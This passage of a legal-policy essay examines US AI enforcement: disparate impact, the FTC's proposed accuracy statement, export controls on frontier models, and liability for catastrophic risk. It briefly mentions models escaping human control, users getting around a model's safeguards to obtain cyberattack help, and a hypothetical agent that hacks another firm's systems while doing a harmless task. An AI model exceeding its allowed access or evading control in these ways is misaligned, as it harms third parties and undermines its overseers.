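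These suits target the company that built the model, which would be hard to hold liable under the Rytr theory. Under product law, liability depends on whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, and plaintiffs need not show that the company intended or knew of a particular misuse. The Florida ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but because the case settled, it will not clarify for other developers what a safe design requires.

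### The statutes stayed and the policy changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC had taken its AI guidance off its website in January, and in September it moved to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The CFPB, which had withdrawn its credit circular in May, proposed in November to remove disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

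The federal retreat from disparate impact has not repealed any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. An agency that ignores disparate impact can still pursue a company like iTutorGroup, whose software applied an explicit age limit, but it is unlikely to pursue one like SafeRent. Few developers deliberately tell a model to discriminate, so federal enforcers have withdrawn from the kind of case that AI is most likely to produce.

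Kelley and Rogers, writing about AI and employment in December 2025, thought that agency statements like the withdrawn guidance had been of little use. They complained that the agencies had confirmed the obvious, that discrimination law covers AI, and had given employers little help in obeying it. That criticism is fair to the joint statement, which gives an employer no test to apply to its software, but less fair to the detailed guidance the agencies issued separately. The EEOC had told employers in 2023 that they could be liable for a tool bought from a vendor, and the CFPB had told lenders which reasons for refusing credit were too vague.

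Defenders of the agencies can reply that in American law the detail usually comes from cases, and some of it has. A retailer can use the Rite Aid complaint as a list of precautions, and a software vendor now knows that it may count as an employer's agent. But settlements create no binding precedent, and employers learned from iTutorGroup only that they may not reject applicants for being old. Cases are also slow. Mobley sued in February 2023, and more than two years later the court was still deciding who could join him, so the guidance would have been more useful to an employer choosing software in the meantime.

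### Who can still bring a case

Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact in jobs and housing, whatever the federal agencies do, but they need a lawyer and evidence about software they cannot inspect. They cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC enforces it.

State attorneys general have more resources and their own consumer laws, many modeled on Section 5. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over claims that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Utah, Texas and Arkansas have taken action against Snap over My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reports that Snap had called the chatbot safe for young users, while the states say it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from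 a parent. The FTC had also referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. Ferguson dissented, saying the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment.

Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states are doing some of the enforcement that the four federal agencies promised in 2023, so a company's legal risk depends partly on where its customers live.

### A federal law turned against state law

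In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception displaces state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the result, which the commissioners proposed in July by two votes to none. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

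1. AI companies tell users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, misleads those users.
3. A company cannot excuse the deception by saying that a state law required it.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, and federal law displaces it.

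Ordinary errors do not make a company liable, but it must not mislead people about how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing what its system aims for, though a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC's main example of a suspect state law is Colorado's AI Act, which legislators have since revised. The FTC is concerned that developers who may be liable for their customers' discrimination will alter their models' answers to protect themselves.

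The fourth step is the weakest. Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised Khan at the FTC, points out that a company can obey both laws by disclosing how it complies with Colorado's. That leaves the FTC to argue that the state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law, a theory that courts have narrowed. Ferguson himself called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might answer that state law may push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. But the FTC has not shown that Colorado's law requires anyone to deceive a customer.

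EPIC also disputes the second step in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so a company that removes bias is doing what they expect. EPIC adds that algorithmic discrimination is itself unfair under Section 5, as the FTC had found in Rite Aid's case, and that only Congress can preempt the states here. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

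The premise that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate is also doubtful. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says this premise contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. If the plaintiffs in the SafeRent suit were right, for example, the score ignored a voucher that would have paid much of the rent, and counting it would have made the score both fairer and more accurate at predicting whether the landlord would be paid.

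Free-speech groups object on other grounds. EFF (2026), with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which answers are accurate enough. At the free-market Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) dislike Colorado's law, as the FTC does, because they think it forces developers to change what their models say. But they do not want the FTC to become an "arbiter of truth" instead. The precedents the FTC cites involve facts it could check, such as hidden fees or health claims not backed by a study. Against AI companies it cites slogans, including xAI's description of its Grok model as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Inserra et al. ask whether the FTC could also sue *The New York Times* for not living up to its slogan, "All the News That's Fit to Print".

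The proposal may even increase regulation of AI companies. Moriarty notes that if users reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring advertisers, or to keep their data secure, a later commission could use the same theory of implied promises to enforce those expectations. The proposal might also put safety measures at risk. Inserra and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which the company re-released with filters that send certain dangerous questions to a weaker model. Read literally, the proposal would count this as steering users away from the answer they asked for. A clear notice would probably be a defense, but the FTC has not said how clear it would have to be.

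## Whether existing law reaches catastrophic risks from frontier models

The enforcement cases since 2023 concern products that misled, misjudged or hurt people. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, might also help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or might themselves escape human control. Bender and Hanna advised policymakers to disregard such dangers. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, took them seriously and asked in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) what the federal government could do about them without a new statute.

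The institute asked whether existing powers could support a system for tracking and licensing the chips behind frontier models, the training of those models and their release. It answered "no", because a complete system would almost certainly need Congress to act. It also surveyed existing powers that could do part of the job. The survey was deliberately broad and included a 1934 law on closing radio stations in an emergency. The Defense Production Act, export controls and Section 5 were among the more promising powers.

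### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950, lets the President direct industry for "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. One section lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to require developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, their safety tests and their protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The government therefore tracked frontier models under existing law until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

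Title I of the Act also lets the President prioritize government contracts and allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions. The institute judged this unlikely in its survey, because recent administrations had hesitated to use Title I fully. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used it mainly to speed up production of masks and ventilators, and the Biden administration never used the power to allocate.

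The Act doesn't require a president to use these powers for safety. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, threatening to use the Act against the limits the company wanted on military use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press).

The Defense Production Act's future is also uncertain. A House committee voted 41-0 in April 2026 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets 11 December 2026 as the date when most of the Act will lapse unless Congress extends it again.

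### Export controls and the Fable 5 order

The Commerce Department can require a license before anyone exports listed goods, software or technology, and showing such an item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department can also impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. When the institute wrote its survey, the department had used these powers mainly on chips.

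In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule extended export controls to AI models. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. That document also restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

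The department went further on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. The letter followed reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department let selected organizations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had made what The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes as security commitments.

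The best evidence that existing law can reach frontier risk is that an official used export controls to take a leading model off the market in one evening, which is more than most licensing proposals would allow. But the legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that its own opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. A Harvard Law Review blog essay found it odd that the department's letter justified a restriction on all foreign nationals by citing a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the authority plausible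 and the facts unclear. One customer with staff in Canada sued, and the controls ended less than three weeks after they began.

The theory depends on foreign access, so even if the courts accept it, the department would have no obvious way to stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States, using it internally or selling it only to Americans. The export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can download, so a developer may be able to escape them by publishing its weights. If the government tried to prevent publication, it might face a free-speech challenge like those that defeated controls on encryption software in the 1990s. The institute thought the government's case would be stronger for weights, which people cannot read, than for source code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is still unclear whether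 weights are speech.

The order also lacked a published standard, so other developers could not have learned from it what tests to run or what safeguards would be enough. Ten days earlier, a presidential order had set up a voluntary review of new models, lasting up to 30 days, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Cato Institute, usually wary of new regulation, concluded that the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for AI.

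### Consumer law and a pathogen

Section 5 applies even without a foreign user, but only if consumers suffer an injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to hurt himself, as families allege in the wrongful-death suits. He is a consumer and the injury is grave. He could hardly have avoided it, since he had no way to know how the software would behave after months of conversation. The company would struggle to name a benefit that depends on leaving the fault in place. Such a case fits the test, though the FTC would still have to prove the facts.

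If a model gave a stranger the missing steps for making a pathogen, the injury would be far larger and the victims could do even less to avoid it. But many of them would never have used the product, and the harm would depend on a criminal's decision. The FTC may act against likely injury, and the institute argued that it could also pursue a developer for supplying the means of someone else's wrongdoing. That argument looks weaker since the FTC abandoned its case against Rytr, which rested partly on the same doctrine.

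Weighing the benefits is even harder. To act before an attack, the FTC would have to show that the risk was significant rather than speculative, then weigh it against the model's value to millions of lawful users. Its staff are experts in advertising and competition rather than virology. Commentators cited in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reasonably called the ban on unfair practices an "awkward tool" for weapons risks.

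The institute nevertheless saw a use for it as a stopgap. From the 2000s on, the FTC sued companies with poor data security, arguing that carelessness with customers' data was unfair. Most settled and agreed to specified security practices and outside audits. The FTC could try the same with AI developers, one at a time, and ask for the deletion of models built illegally. Such settlements could require safety practices before Congress acted, though the institute did not think they could permanently replace licensing. They also depend on who runs the agency, as the Rytr reversal showed.

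The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 does not clearly cover the developer of a frontier model either. The Act criminalizes developing a biological weapon or knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organization in doing so, and it lets the government ask a court to stop such conduct in advance. A person who used a model to make a pathogen as a weapon would plainly be guilty. But the model's developer knows only that some unknown customer might misuse it, and no court has decided whether that counts as "knowingly" assisting.

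### When the harm is larger than the company

A victim can sue a company for negligence without proving that it knew of a particular crime. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. Courts often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The prospect of paying damages should persuade companies to take such precautions without any regulator telling them to.

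Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Liability does worse than regulation when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it is likely to escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace. Liability does better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and precautions, and it can save administrative costs because courts act only after an accident.

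Catastrophic risks from frontier models meet both conditions that count against relying on liability. Investigators may never learn which model, if any, helped to make a pathogen, and the damage could exceed the value of any company. In a hypothetical case, a firm worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could halve that chance for $200 million a year. Doing so would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but would reduce the firm's own expected losses by only $25 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

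| Yearly figures | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss with it | $500 million | $25 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $25 million |
| Saving minus the $200 million cost | $300 million gain | $175 million loss |

The firm's losses are small because they cannot exceed its assets. In the table, the firm must pay even if it was careful, but under negligence law a careful firm might owe nothing. That would raise its saving from taking the precaution to $50 million, still a quarter of what the precaution costs. The firm would therefore save money by refusing the precaution, even though a court would call it careless for doing so.

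The gap narrows as firms grow. Under the table's assumptions, the precaution would pay for itself at a firm worth $400 billion, and some AI developers belong to companies worth more than that. But if victims could prove their case only half the time, the firm would have to be worth $800 billion.

#### Punitive damages and insurance

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that point to a risk of catastrophe. The firm would then pay for the risk it had taken as well as the damage it had done.

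In the example, the firm could not pay for $950 billion of the possible harm, so it can ignore $950 million a year in expected harm. If it has one warning accident a year on average, a court could charge it $950 million each time. If the precaution also halves the number of warning accidents, it saves the firm $500 million a year, the same amount it saves society. But if warning accidents happen once a century, the charge would have to be $95 billion, which the firm could not pay either. Weil's method therefore works only if warning accidents are fairly frequent and courts can link them to the larger danger.

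It also needs a change in the law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation would be constitutional.

Compulsory insurance would not depend on a warning accident. A fair premium to cover the whole $1 trillion would be $1 billion a year, falling to $500 million if the firm took the precaution, so the insurer would have a reason to inspect the firm and reward care. But it would be hard to find an insurer that could pay the claim or estimate the odds of an event that has never happened. Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the United States. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, leaving the largest losses to Congress and the victims.

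#### Private governance

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, has similar doubts about liability but also distrusts a central regulator. He proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that chose to join and met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete with one another, and government would supervise them to keep them from competing through leniency. They would examine the whole company, because models change almost weekly and a fixed threshold soon covers the wrong ones.

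Ball thinks existing law suits self-driving cars and robots reasonably well. For frontier models, he argues that policing harmful uses is not enough, even if done well. His plan would need a new statute, so he rejects the claim that existing law is enough, despite his dislike of regulators.

The plan's weakness is that its reward depends on how much liability a company escapes. In the example, protection from a catastrophic lawsuit is worth at most $50 million a year to the firm, too little to cover a $200 million precaution. Protection from many smaller suits might make joining worthwhile, but victims of misuse would then lose a claim against the developer, and the certifiers' standards would have to be good enough to justify that loss.

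### Harm that no person intended

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own, to collect prices from the web. To get past a login page, the agent breaks into another firm's computers and damages files there.

Prosecutors might charge a person who attacked a computer system under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Its central offenses require intentionally entering a computer without permission or intentionally damaging it. If an AI agent carried out the attack after a user asked it for something harmless, it is unclear whose intent a court would examine. The developer may even have tried to prevent attacks. A company can be guilty through the intent of its employees, but a model is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as a person. Prosecutors would have to find a human who meant the attack to happen or was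 practically certain that it would.

A victim could still sue the operator or the developer for negligence, which requires a lack of reasonable care but not intent. That remedy works when an agent wrecks a small company's files, but the liable firm could not pay the damages from a catastrophe.

"Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes another answer. It would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights or full legal personhood, and require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. A court could then ask whether the agent's conduct violated a duty, without having to identify a guilty person. No one can usefully fine or imprison a model, so the duty would have to take effect through the agent's design, and someone would have to check that design before the agent was deployed.

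The proposal takes Khan's principle further than she did by denying the agent itself any exemption from laws that bind people. But legislators would have to extend most of those laws to the agent, and a test before deployment would be a new requirement.

### What the newer laws require in advance

California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws that impose some duties before harm occurs. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both apply mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

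| | Main duties before harm | Reporting of serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Write, publish and follow safety protocols | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
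| EU AI Act | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Before these laws, a company that published a false safety plan could face a deception case under Section 5, but it could avoid that risk by publishing nothing. The new laws remove that option, and they let officials act on a missing report or a broken promise without waiting for a consumer to be injured.

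None of the three is a licensing system. A California developer writes its own plan, and no official has to approve a model before release. The fines are also small compared with the sums in the worked example. A $1 million fine would not deter a firm that would save $175 million by skipping a precaution, though publicity and the European penalty might have more effect.

Some of the laws' sponsors consider them insufficient. In September 2026, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues asked the frontier laboratories to agree on a slower pace of development, with independent checks, because they thought the technology was likely to advance faster than government could respond (*Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Under existing law, competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives them a defense if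 the President approves their agreement. Section 708 is one of the few sections of the Act with no expiry date.

### Replies from the defenders of existing law

Those who prefer existing law can answer that early rules also have drawbacks. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance to support Thierer's advice to wait for actual problems. Being able to postpone an investment is valuable to a company because it may learn more before committing its money. Legislators who wait likewise keep the chance to write a better rule.

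He was writing mainly about Texas and Virginia bills on discrimination and other everyday uses of AI. His argument is strong there because a bad rule can last for decades and courts can compensate many victims. The expected loss from waiting is greater for frontier risk. In the worked example, each year without the precaution costs society a net $300 million, so waiting makes sense only if a year's learning is worth more than that. This result depends on the invented odds, and someone who thinks the real odds are a hundred times lower would wait. But the option to wait is valuable because society can learn and do better, and a catastrophe removes that chance.

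Shavell's conditions also give the defenders some support. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, and a regulator may choose the wrong test. Ball gives the example of several legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training, which would have missed the first reasoning models. Those models were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability in other ways.

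On biological risk, the defenders' best argument is that the law can control laboratory materials instead of models. To build a pathogen, an attacker may need to order DNA from a company that makes it. The institute's survey cites an argument that a 2002 statute on dangerous pathogens already lets the Department of Health and Human Services require those companies to check orders against a list of known threats. Such a rule would work whichever model the attacker used, including one downloaded from abroad and beyond the reach of American licensing. It would not stop an attacker who could make the DNA himself, and it would not address cyberattacks, for which a model may supply the whole weapon.
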